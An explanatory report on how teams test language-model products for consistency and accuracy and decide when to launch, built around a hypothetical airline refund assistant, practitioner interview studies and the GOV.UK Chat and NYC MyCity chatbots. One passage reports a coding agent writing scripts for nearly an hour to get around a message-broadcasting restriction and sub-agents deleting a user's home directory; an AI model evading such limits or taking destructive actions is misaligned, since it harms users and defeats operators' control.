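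With few runs, the (2*p* − 1)² formula makes a product look more consistent than it is. A task with an even chance of success should score 0, but over five runs its score averages 0.2, because the observed share of successes usually differs from one half by chance. Comparing every pair of runs corrects this. If four of five runs succeed, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so the score is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.2, instead of the formula's 0.36.

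A product that always succeeds is also consistent, so perfect accuracy would make separate tests of consistency unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. Under the formula, outcome consistency can be anywhere between 0.64 and 1 at 90% accuracy, but it can't fall below 0.96 at 99%. Even at 99% accuracy, pass^5 could be as low as 0.95.

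### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, *τ*-bench, is an earlier version of the customer-service test used for the refund checks. Half of its airline tasks had faults such as wrong reference answers, so the team kept only the 26 that had passed an earlier check. The agents attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it.

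Outcome consistency was low across all the models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all since superseded. The agents usually chose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order. For a refund, the order can matter as much as the result, because an agent that checks the passenger's identity after paying has broken the rules even if the passenger was entitled to the money. Costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, which makes the product harder to budget for.

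Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Pinhanez and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. They asked each question ten times and called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. Most small models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, were consistent on about 50% to 80% of general-knowledge questions at low temperatures, while three larger models were consistent on 96% to 99%.

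The type of task probably explains much of this difference. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, and a stronger model tends to be more certain which one to pick. In a task with 20 steps, a strong model has many chances to take different but reasonable paths, some of which fail. An airline can't infer from a model's size how consistent its assistant will be, and a cheaper model may be as consistent as an expensive one.

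To test the effect of rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction and divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on the open-ended GAIA tasks, where a slightly different reading can send an agent on a different web search. The ratio can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording changes ten wrong approvals to correct refusals and ten correct approvals to wrong refusals, accuracy stays the same even though 20 passengers get a different decision. The airline should therefore compare the decisions on each claim before and after rewording.

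Tests should also spread the facts over several messages, as passengers do. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code and database queries. The models scored about 90% on average when they received all the information at once, but 65% when a simulated user revealed it one piece at a time. Most of the decline came from a wider gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then stick to the wrong answer. A refund assistant might refuse a claim for a two-hour delay and still refuse it after the passenger adds that the airline later cancelled the flight.

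### Disagreement as a sign of hallucination

A model that is inventing an answer may give a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when researchers asked it three times for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that relies on this, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict.

The experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues shows both the value of this check and its main weakness. The table gives results at temperature 1.0, where the runs vary most. The last column is calculated from the researchers' rounded percentages. A question counts as wrong in that column if the model's most common answer was wrong.

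| Model | Questions with the same answer at least 9 times in 10 | Correct among those | Wrong questions that disagreement flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 50% | 86% | About 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 87% | 88% | About 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 83% | About 20% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 98% | 71% | About 6% |

For the small Llama model, disagreement between runs is a useful warning of error. Its accuracy over all runs was 62%, compared with 86% on the questions it answered consistently. But it answered only half the questions consistently, and the check would have flagged 21% of all questions even though the model's most common answer was right. The larger models made most of their mistakes consistently. They repeated the same wrong answer on 10% to 29% of questions across the temperatures tested.

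If an outdated refund page made the assistant answer "90 days" every time, the answers would be consistent but wrong. Agreement between runs therefore shouldn't replace a check against the current policy, though disagreement can help the assistant decide when to abstain.

The check catches fewer errors at a low temperature. At 0.3, disagreement would have flagged only about 12% of the questions Qwen got wrong, because the model nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same question again. A team can therefore run this check at a higher temperature than it uses for the answers passengers see.

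Pinhanez and colleagues chose the rule of nine matching answers out of ten to represent 99% consistency, but a model that gives its usual answer only 90% of the time would still pass about 74% of the time. Ten runs also cost roughly ten times as much as one, although the product can stop early once no answer can reach nine. Fu and colleagues suggest using the token probabilities from a single run to find the places where the model was nearly undecided. This would be cheaper, but it requires a supplier that provides those probabilities.

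### Making outcomes more repeatable

Ordinary code makes refund decisions repeatable only if the model extracts the same facts from the passenger's messages each time, so the team should test that step too. A fixed form for those facts leaves fewer tokens that can vary. It also lets the assistant collect details over several messages and submit them together, which avoids some of the problems Laban and Hayashi found.

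For common questions, the airline can return a stored, approved answer without calling the model. This is fast and cheap, but the product still has to recognise that "Can I get my money back?" and "How do refunds work?" call for the same answer, and staff must replace the stored answer whenever the policy changes. Stored answers can also make a model look more consistent in a test than it is. Pinhanez and colleagues used open models partly for this reason, because commercial services may reuse earlier answers without telling customers.

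Voting, in which the product runs a query several times and uses the most common decision, works when a model is usually right but sometimes wrong. If each run has an independent 90% chance of being correct, the majority of five runs is correct 99.1% of the time, and outcome consistency rises from 0.64 to 0.97. Voting does not help a product that always fails on the same 10% of queries. It can reduce accuracy on a hard query. If each run is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

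Voting multiplies the cost of each decision, and it only works if the votes are counted before the assistant acts. Five runs can each propose a refund, and the code can then count the votes and make one payment. If each run could use the payment tool, the passenger might receive five refunds.

To catch changes over weeks, the airline can save a set of claims with known decisions and rerun them several times after each update. It then checks whether any individual decisions have changed, even if average accuracy has not. A passenger who appeals in June may ask why the assistant approved a friend's identical claim in March, and the airline can answer only if it has kept a record of the model, prompt and policy in use at the time.

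### When variation is useful

Some products need variety. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ten ideas every time would score perfectly for consistency but be of little use. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an agent that can try different routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. They recommend that teams choose which kinds of consistency to require and omit any that conflict with the product's purpose.

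This is a good reason to avoid a single consistency target for every product, but it doesn't justify different refunds for identical claims. The airline can let the model vary its apology or the order of an explanation while code keeps the decision and the amount the same. LLM-42 applies a similar division to whole requests, making them repeatable only when customers ask and running all others normally.

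Variation is also useful during testing. With the temperature at zero and a batch-invariant server, a tester could run a claim 100 times and see one answer, even if the model was almost evenly split between approving and refusing it. Rewording the claim or raising the temperature would show how close the decision was.

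## How product teams test when time is short

Many product teams don't have time to run one refund claim 100 times and then reword it. Interviews with these teams show they rely heavily on a quicker method, in which someone tries the product, reads the answers and decides whether they seem good enough.

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly rented ones, between February and May 2025. The products included a legal research tool, a voice assistant for cars and software that summarises clinical conversations. Seven of the 19 worked at organisations with more than 500 people, and six at organisations with 50 or fewer. The researchers identified ten practices:

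| Practice | What it involves | People who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | Trying the product and judging the answers by feel | 12 |
| User feedback | Collecting ratings and watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert review | Having, for example, lawyers check legal answers | 15 |
| Automated tests | Using standard metrics, public rankings or model judges | 13 |
| Working out criteria | Turning "appropriate" into something a tester can check | 14 |
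| Choosing metrics | Picking measures that colleagues can understand and act on | 14 |
| Building reusable tests | Replacing one-off checks with shared tools and test sets | 11 |
| Agreeing on goals | Holding meetings to settle what to measure | 13 |
| Keeping records | Saving definitions, prompts and reference answers | 6 |
| Arguing for testing | Persuading managers to give it time and money | 10 |

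Most people who used vibe checks struggled to explain what they did, and only three could describe it fairly clearly. The most methodical was a designer working on a creative-writing assistant, who ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and imagined each answer spoken aloud. The designer then gave each answer a mark out of ten in a huge spreadsheet, based on personal judgment of how it sounded. A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement used a vibe check to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch of answers with different models, prompts and settings, and asked users to rate them.

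Users' ratings often reveal little about what went wrong. The researcher on the legal product said a thumbs down can't show which of several errors the tool made. Nahar and colleagues found that privacy rules often stop developers at Microsoft from reading customers' conversations. Teams there track whether people notice a feature, try it and keep the result, and some count how often the assistant apologises. None of these signals would catch a refund assistant that confidently states the wrong deadline to a passenger who believes it.

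Watching people use a product can reveal more. An interviewee who worked on the car assistant described tests in which the assistant did something only roughly related to what the user had asked for, and the user was delighted by what the engineers saw as a bug.

### How much of the testing is manual

Manual testing is also common at large companies with their own testing tools. Nahar and colleagues received 332 survey responses at Microsoft, but only 182 covered language models. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported that testing took manual effort. Van der Maden and colleagues cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, but it is the share of respondents who reported manual effort.

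In the same survey, Nahar and colleagues report that 36.3% agreed with a statement combining several complaints, including that many teams lack proper or consistent ways to evaluate their products. The statement also said that no effective methods exist for testing non-deterministic models, whose answers vary, beyond basic health checks. The figure doesn't measure agreement with that second complaint alone. Van der Maden and colleagues appear to have reversed the figure's meaning, since they report that only 36.3% of teams have proper evaluation mechanisms. Microsoft's researchers got responses from fewer than 3% of the people they emailed, so the results may not represent the company's other developers.

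About half of the Microsoft respondents had used model judges, compared with three of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed. Microsoft provides its teams with software for this, which may explain part of the difference. Some teams used a judge even where ordinary code would have been more reliable, such as for checking the syntax of generated code.

Teams that run agents also depend on people for testing. Of the 31 people who told Pan and colleagues how their teams evaluate agents, 74% used human checks, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules, and many combined methods. In the accompanying interviews, every team with a model judge also had people review its work. The judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts checked the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the others.

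Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. Building a benchmark can be slow, and two teams in regulated fields had spent months collecting and labelling data. Live results can also be slow, since an AI insurance agent's mistake may show up only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

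Running the tests also costs money. Parnin and colleagues interviewed 26 engineers, 14 of whom worked at Microsoft, and excluded people with extensive machine-learning experience. One engineer estimated that each test cost one or two cents. Another had started automating tests but had to stop because of the cost, and instead ran a small set by hand after large changes. A third had to suspend even manual tests because they were slowing down the live product.

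One team ran each test ten times and passed it if at least seven runs succeeded. A feature that works only 60% of the time would pass such a test about 38% of the time.

The interviews by Parnin and colleagues date from 2023, so their prices are out of date, but newer studies describe similar problems. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents between February and May that year. Eighteen said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's work was good. One said that running the full tests after every code change would be too expensive. Another said that public benchmarks stopped being useful within about three months because developers deliberately optimised for them.

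Smaller companies may have even less capacity for testing. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 27 AI companies connected with a startup accelerator. At 19 of them, developers did the testing as a side task. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and 17 had little confidence that a model update had improved it.

All these figures are self-reported. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) provide some of the only evidence that doesn't rely on developers' own accounts. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, they examined the code, tests and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects and found that quality checks mainly covered basic functions and limits on high-risk actions. Commercial teams may do more in private.

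### Why a low score does not show what to fix

Of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements. The researchers call this the "results-actionability gap".

Sometimes the feedback is too general to act on. One small team asked people to try its training chatbot, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team hadn't noticed this and accepted that it had to do something. But it couldn't tell from her complaint whether to change the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation.

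A precise score can be just as hard to use, because several parts of the product contribute to each answer. Suppose the airline's assistant wrongly tells a passenger that a four-hour delay doesn't qualify for a refund. Several different faults could produce that answer:

| Where the fault is | What happened | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search returned only the page on cancelled flights | Change the search |
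| Refund page | The page still gives an old five-hour limit | Update the page |
| System prompt | An instruction to be brief made the model leave out the rule on delays | Rewrite the instruction |
| Model | The model had the right rule but applied it wrongly | Try another model, or let code apply the rule |

The test records a wrong answer whether the search, the prompt or the model caused it. Supplying the right page by hand can rule out the search, but it doesn't show whether the prompt or the model is at fault. A fault can also come from how the parts work together. For example, a short prompt might work well with one search method and badly with another that returns longer passages.

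A data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that a problem might come from "the combination of these six things", and that finding the cause meant developing a separate set of tests. If each of six parts had only two settings, there would be 64 combinations, and testing them all on 400 queries would take 25,600 runs.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. With six parts, this requires only seven versions, including the original, but it can miss a fault that disappears only when the team changes two parts together. This method also requires a test large enough to distinguish an improvement from chance. If an assistant has an 80% chance of answering each of 50 queries correctly, the chance that two runs of the same version will differ by at least four correct answers is more than one in three. One developer whom Lyu and colleagues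 interviewed couldn't tell whether a failed test was due to randomness or to a flaw in the agent's design.

The software around a model can greatly affect its score. When Lu and colleagues tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in the coding product Claude Code and 53.5 in Codex, another coding product. A team that saw only the lower score might have replaced the model when it needed to change the software.

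Even when the cause is clear, a team may not have decided what to do about a bad result. A researcher at a company that makes case-management software asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness. The best answer was that they would monitor the trend, and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product if the score were bad enough. If the team had agreed on a launch condition before the test, it would have had to answer that question.

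### Late findings and late safety work

The data scientist who described the six interacting parts also said that testers who find a problem late in development have "a problem without a solution", so their colleagues reply, "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later". The team is left with known faults that nobody wants to pay to fix.

A late finding is probably easier to override when its cause is unknown. The manager can estimate what a week's delay would cost, but the testers can't promise that a week will be enough to fix the problem. The same data scientist had used STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, to link each test to a requirement. A failed test then showed which requirement the product didn't meet, though the team might still have to find the faulty part.

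Safety work can also start too late. A researcher who works on filtering media content told van der Maden and colleagues that she tries to join projects while teams are still working out the idea, to avoid "tacking safety on as a mitigation at the very end". Another interviewee said that some teams launch without evaluating their product at all. A designer of voice systems for vehicles said that early user tests matter only if they help the project win more funding.

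Some builders of coding agents choose speed even when they know the danger. One told Lyu and colleagues that "we run with our eyes closed" for efficiency and deal with problems as they occur. Other interviewees described serious failures. In one, an agent wrote scripts for nearly an hour until it got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another, thousands of sub-agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. In the accompanying survey of 80 builders, 81% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by intercepting an agent's actions or restricting its permissions.

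The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed also put the quality of answers ahead of security. They relied on restrictions such as read-only access for much of their protection. This may be reasonable for an internal tool under close supervision, but it is riskier for an airline's public assistant, which has to make payments.

A compulsory review makes late findings harder to ignore. Microsoft requires each team to get approval from its Deployment Safety Board before releasing a feature built on a language model, and again after a significant change, such as a new model. But one engineer told Parnin and colleagues that a responsible AI assessment took two weeks, compared with one or two days for a security or privacy review. A team that leaves such an assessment until the end has to delay the launch or hope that the reviewers find nothing.

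None of these studies shows how often companies override late findings. People who volunteer to discuss testing may care about it more than their colleagues, and may remember the times someone overruled them. They may also describe their own work too favourably.

### Who cares about hallucination, accuracy and repeatability

No study here asked people to rank these three concerns, and the closest survey questions combined them. Pan and colleagues had 29 people rank five broad challenges in running agents. Eleven put "core technical performance" first, more than chose any other category. That category included speed and the ability to serve more users, as well as "consistent, correct behavior", which covers both accuracy and repeatability.

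One statement in Nahar and colleagues' survey covered both non-determinism and hallucination, and 57.7% of respondents reported the problem. Respondents could have agreed with the statement even if they worried only about varying answers or only about invented facts.

Individual remarks give some idea of people's priorities. The researcher on the legal product said his employer cared most about avoiding hallucinations, while the technical staff concentrated on the system's settings. He thought the users and the vendor probably had other priorities. An engineer working on the clinical software worried about the accuracy of every word, because one mistake can undermine a whole report.

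At a meeting about quality, the case-management company found that its designers, product managers and technical staff took the word to mean the user's experience, while its AI engineers meant something else. The group settled on groundedness as its measure, partly because the product managers understood it best. It was also the measure people were "rejecting the least", which is a weak reason to choose it.

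People also disagree about what a failed test means. One Microsoft interviewee said engineers often expect every test to pass, as they would with ordinary code. The interviewee was content with 63 failures on a benchmark because they showed the system's limits. For the refund assistant, the code that calculates payments should pass every test, but the team needs to agree on an acceptable error rate for the model's explanations.

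These remarks come mostly from people who build and test products, and they can't show what each profession generally wants. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies available by August 2025, found that researchers often concentrate on engineers, responsible AI specialists and people who study users. Product managers, lawyers, executives and procurement staff also influence these decisions, but researchers know less about them. Most of the studies it reviewed covered older kinds of machine learning, so their findings may not apply to products built on language models.

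### Are vibe checks a stopgap?

Researchers disagree about whether teams should replace informal checks. Zhou and colleagues, who studied text-generation systems before the boom in language models that began in 2022, found people in an "in-between phase" of using whatever metrics they could get. Nahar and colleagues likewise treat manual testing as slow and inefficient. On this view, informal checks are a stopgap until teams have better methods.

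Van der Maden and colleagues think such checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models. They give four reasons:

- Suppliers build models for general use, so standard benchmarks reveal little about a particular product.
- Many answers have no single correct version, and users can reasonably disagree about their quality.
- Familiar metrics often fail to reflect what users experience or to show what the team should change.
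- New testing tools can take more time to learn than they seem to save.

They want researchers to help teams make their judgements more systematic, using established methods such as watching people work with the product.

Their second reason is strong for a creative-writing assistant but weak for a question about a refund deadline, which the airline's policy settles. The fourth could equally support the stopgap view, because easier tools would remove the problem. The interviews show that teams use vibe checks, but not that they need them. None of the studies tested whether teams that use test sets release fewer faults than teams that rely on vibe checks. Van der Maden and colleagues also acknowledge that their backgrounds influenced their decision to treat some problems as fundamental rather than temporary.

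Many people who use informal checks want something more structured. Eleven of the 19 interviewees were already trying to build reusable tests. In a survey for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 82% of respondents had tested models informally, and 83% were interested in tools that would structure or automate the process. The survey covered model users in general, not product teams specifically.

The interviews by Lyu and colleagues suggest that some teams have moved further and increasingly write their evaluation criteria early and use the results to guide development. One team built benchmarks for almost every feature. But 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and they were building coding agents, whose output a computer can often test by running it. An airline can't check a refund explanation in the same way. Even with these advantages, most interviewees didn't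 trust their results.

Vibe checks help teams discover what kinds of mistakes a product makes, but they are a poor way to estimate how often it makes them. If an assistant gets 3% of queries wrong, someone who tries 20 typical queries has a 54% chance of seeing no mistakes. The airline can start with a vibe check, then turn each wrong answer about refunds into a test query with a reference answer from the policy. It will still need passengers to judge things like whether the assistant sounds patronising.

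## Dividing a small testing budget and deciding to launch

Suppose the airline's refund experts have time to grade 2,000 answers before the assistant goes live. The team has to choose the queries and decide which results would stop the launch. It can work in four steps:

1. Rank the hazards by likelihood times damage.
2. Assign most of the tests to the worst hazards.
3. Write down the launch conditions, and the action that each possible result will trigger, before seeing any results.
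4. Release the product in stages.

### Ranking the hazards

A hazard's expected loss is its likelihood multiplied by the damage it would cause. The table uses invented figures for an assistant that receives 1,000 queries a day.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Average damage | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant states a refund rule that the airline does not have | 30 in 1,000 queries | $36 | $1,080 |
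| Two passengers with identical claims get different outcomes | 10 in 1,000 | $50 | $500 |
| The assistant pays a refund that nobody authorised | 1 in 2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| The assistant tells a passenger to skip a dose of medicine | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $50 |

Early estimates will be rough. Complaint records and an afternoon of trying the product may only show whether a fault affects one query in 30 or one in 3,000, but that is usually enough to rank it.

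Medical advice ranks last because the table assumes that only one bad answer in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, at a cost of $5 million. But it is the only listed hazard that could kill someone. Rabanser and colleagues also measure risk as the probability of a violation times its severity, but they leave risk out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average score, so they treat any decline in safety as breaking a separate, hard limit. The airline can likewise give every hazard that could cause irreversible damage its own test, however low it ranks.

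Some high-ranking hazards need few graded answers. Software can look for unauthorised refunds by comparing each payment with the rules, so the team can try thousands of times to trigger one without taking up the experts' time. The team should run these tests on a copy of the payment system, because tests of agents can do real damage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI is isolating its testing environments more strictly after its models breached the AI company Hugging Face.

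### Dividing the 2,000 answers

The team could run 2,000 queries once each, or 400 queries five times each. The experts grade the same number of answers either way, but the two tests don't measure accuracy equally well. The variance of the accuracy estimate is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

where *n* is the number of queries and *k* is the number of runs of each. *B* is the variance between queries, which is large when some queries are much harder than others. *W* is the variance within queries, which is large when the same query often succeeds on one run and fails on the next.

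If the experts mark each answer as correct or not, *B* and *W* add up to accuracy × (1 − accuracy). With *B* = 0.06 and *W* = 0.03, the total is 0.09, which fits an assistant with 90% accuracy. For example, it might always succeed on 84% of queries, always fail on 4%, and succeed half the time on the other 12%.

The square root of the variance is the standard error, and the true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For the two tests, it is

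- 2,000 queries once: √(0.06/2,000 + 0.03/2,000) = 0.0067, or about 0.7 percentage points
- 400 queries five times: √(0.06/400 + 0.03/2,000) = 0.0128, or about 1.3 points

The second term is the same in both, because the experts grade 2,000 answers each time. But the first term is five times as large with 400 queries, and repeats can't reduce it. Even with unlimited runs of the 400 queries, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. The team could match the precision of the repeated test by running 545 queries once, and the experts would have over 1,400 fewer answers to grade.

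Repeats are useful for measuring repeatability instead. If the airline runs 1,500 queries once, it should get about 150 failures. In the example above, 60 of these come from queries that always fail and 90 from queries with an even chance of failing, but a single run can't distinguish the two groups. The other 90 even-chance queries pass by luck.

A sensible compromise is to run 1,500 queries once and 100 others five times each. This raises the standard error for accuracy only slightly, from about 0.7 to 0.8 points. About 12 of the 100 repeated queries should have an even chance of success, and five runs will give mixed results for about 11 of them.

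The team can also estimate *W* from these runs. For each query, it multiplies the share of runs that succeeded by the share that failed, then by 5/4 to correct for having only five runs. The average over the queries is *W*, and twice *W* is the chance that two runs of the same query get different results, which is 6% here. To apply this figure to all its traffic, the airline has to choose the 100 queries at random. If it picks difficult claims, such as those made on the thirtieth day, it will probably find more faults but can't generalise from the rate.

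### When the stakes justify another split

If staff approve every refund, the airline can reasonably use nearly all 2,000 answers for single runs, because staff will catch many inconsistent decisions. If the assistant decides claims by itself, running 1,000 queries once and 200 claims five times makes more sense. The standard error for accuracy rises to 0.95 points, but the team checks twice as many claims for unequal treatment.

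Rare and irreversible harm needs its own test. Suppose one query in 1,000 is about medicine. A random sample of 1,500 would contain only one or two of these, so the team could run 1,200 ordinary queries once, add 300 medical queries, and keep the 100 repeated claims. If none of the 300 gets a harmful answer, the true rate for medical queries is probably below 1%. At one medical query a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean three or four harmful answers a year. Running fewer ordinary queries raises the standard error for accuracy to 0.87 percentage points, but the medical test seems well worth that loss of precision.

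Repeats also matter more when someone is trying to break the product. An attack that works 5% of the time will usually fail in a single test, but a fraudster who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The team should therefore run each attack many times, ideally with software to grade the results.

Finally, the best number of runs depends on the cost of writing queries. If a new query with its reference answer costs *q* and grading one answer costs *a*, the number of runs that measures accuracy most cheaply is

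*k* = √((*W*/*B*) × (*q*/*a*))

If a query takes 20 minutes to write and an answer takes 2 minutes to grade, *k* is about 2.2, so the team should run each query twice. Five runs would be the most efficient choice only if writing a query took about 50 times as long as grading an answer.

### Writing the conditions before the test

A team that has already seen its results will be tempted to find them acceptable, especially when a launch date is near. The airline can avoid this, and the indecision at the case-management company, by agreeing on a table like the one below before it sees any results and naming the person responsible for each action.

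| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| At most 34 wrong answers to 1,200 ordinary queries | Open the assistant to the first passengers |
| 35 to 72 wrong answers | Let staff use it to draft replies, repair it and retest it |
| More than 72 wrong answers | Limit it to the subjects it handles well, or postpone the launch |
| More than 2 of 100 claims get different decisions over five runs | Have staff approve every refund until the team has fixed the cause |
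| Any unauthorised payment | Launch without the payment tool |
| Any harmful answer to 300 medical queries | Postpone the launch, change the filter and test it on 300 new queries |

The limit of 34 comes from the Wilson interval. The airline wants to be confident that fewer than 4% of answers are wrong, so it requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 4%. With 1,200 queries, that allows 34 wrong answers, or 2.8%. A team with only 400 queries could allow 8, or 2%.

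This condition is strict. An assistant with a true error rate of 3% meets the airline's standard but would pass the test only about 40% of the time. The team should calculate this beforehand. If it expects a rate of about 3%, it can arrange a larger test or decide on the merits that it can tolerate 5%. It should make that decision before the test, because accepting 5% after seeing 36 wrong answers would look like an excuse.

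The team also has to decide what a second attempt requires. An assistant that gets exactly 4% of queries wrong has about a 2% chance of passing. If the team tests it five times, with new queries each time, and counts the best result, the chance rises to about 10%, even with no improvements. Reusing the old queries is worse, because the team may have fixed only the faults those queries revealed. A retest should therefore follow a specific repair and use new queries.

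### Releasing in stages

Even a good test can miss faults that appear only in live use. In a staged release, a company opens its product to a few users first and to more as evidence comes in. The airline could start by having the assistant draft replies for staff, then offer it to one passenger in ten, and then to everyone.

The size of a stage determines which faults it can reveal. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one query in 1,000, the airline needs about 3,000 queries. If one passenger in ten uses the assistant, it receives 100 queries a day and reaches 3,000 in a month. If one passenger in 100 uses it, reaching 3,000 would take 300 days. A very small first stage limits the damage, but a week without visible faults may give the team false confidence to expand it.

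The airline also has to notice faults in the live answers. Three thousand answers are more than the experts graded before launch, so it needs other ways to find errors, such as a model judge that selects suspicious answers and a random sample for the experts to read. When the airline sets the conditions for moving to the next stage, it should also set one for going back, such as returning to draft replies if the experts find that more than 4% of the sampled answers are wrong.

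### GOV.UK Chat

The British government released its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in this way. The chatbot answers questions using pages from the government's website. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of testing, each a couple of weeks long. The first three were internal and included an exercise in which civil servants tried to break the system. About a dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and the team invited 1,000 people to the fifth.

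Nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the GOV.UK chatbot useful. But experts who checked a sample of its answers found a few hallucinations and concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for a government site. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. Users' ratings alone might have made the chatbot look ready, but the Government Digital Service continued testing it for more than two years.

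| Date | Who could use it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1,000 invited users | Accuracy was too low for a public launch |
| From November 2024 | 10,136 users of a web version | They asked 23,838 questions, and the team found that it needed to handle ambiguous ones better |
| 2025 | 641 users of the GOV.UK app | They asked 2,670 questions in four weeks |
| 26 March 2026 | Anyone with the app, without publicity | More than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by mid-May |
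| 14 May 2026 | Anyone with the app | The government announced the launch |

The trial stages had limits set in advance. The UK government capped the web trial at 15,000 business users, according to its press release, *Government’s experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses*. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, a public record of how the tool works, lists a maximum of 2,000 users for the app trial, with their access ending after four weeks. Unlike an open-ended pilot, a trial that ends access by default continues only if someone decides to extend it.

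*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, which the team credits to its data scientists and better models. People scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand for the web trial, and the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions for the app trial. But the share of users who found the chatbot useful was only a little higher than in 2023, at 73% in the app survey, although this survey appears to have had just 45 responses.

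The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria: groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and reputational safety. The team required each change to improve at least one criterion without making another worse. The airline could use the same rule, which prevents a team from raising accuracy by making the chatbot refuse more questions. But the published accounts of the pilots give no pass marks for the criteria, so an outsider can't tell whether 90% accuracy met a launch condition or whether the team decided afterwards that it was good enough.

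*Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reported that performance during the unpublicised release matched the app trial. If accuracy stayed near 90%, more than 1,000 answers probably fell short, though often because they covered only part of the question. The staged release kept this number small compared with a full launch. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users by May, who had to opt in to the chatbot. In September 2026, *Download the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2025) still called the chatbot "a new experimental AI tool".

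### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City also built a chatbot to answer questions from official pages. It launched the MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023 and promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (The City, 2024). According to *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, 2024), the city called the chatbot a pilot but made it available on a public website.

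About five months later, journalists at The Markup found that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. According to Vice's summary of the investigation, the chatbot explained how landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips. Rabanser and colleagues cite the chatbot as an example of a system that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use.

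The city left the chatbot online, Offenhartz reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024). It added a notice telling visitors not to treat the answers as legal advice, but a notice is the weakest type of safeguard in the Department of Defense's ranking. The notice also contradicted the product's purpose, since business owners were using the chatbot to find out what the law allowed. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems and argued that the chatbot had to be used in the real world to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

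There is little sign that it did. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* later concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that he planned to shut it down to help close a city budget gap.

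Both governments let people use a chatbot that made mistakes, and both called the early version a test. The British team limited who could use its chatbot, had experts check the answers, and found the accuracy problem itself. In New York, journalists found the problem after the city offered its chatbot to every business owner.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the staged release, because the British team also waited for better models, and New York could have switched to them too. Neither government had rivals that could take its customers, so the British timetable may be unrealistic for a company. But the first five phases took only a few months and were enough to show that the chatbot wasn't ready.

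### Release decisions at OpenAI

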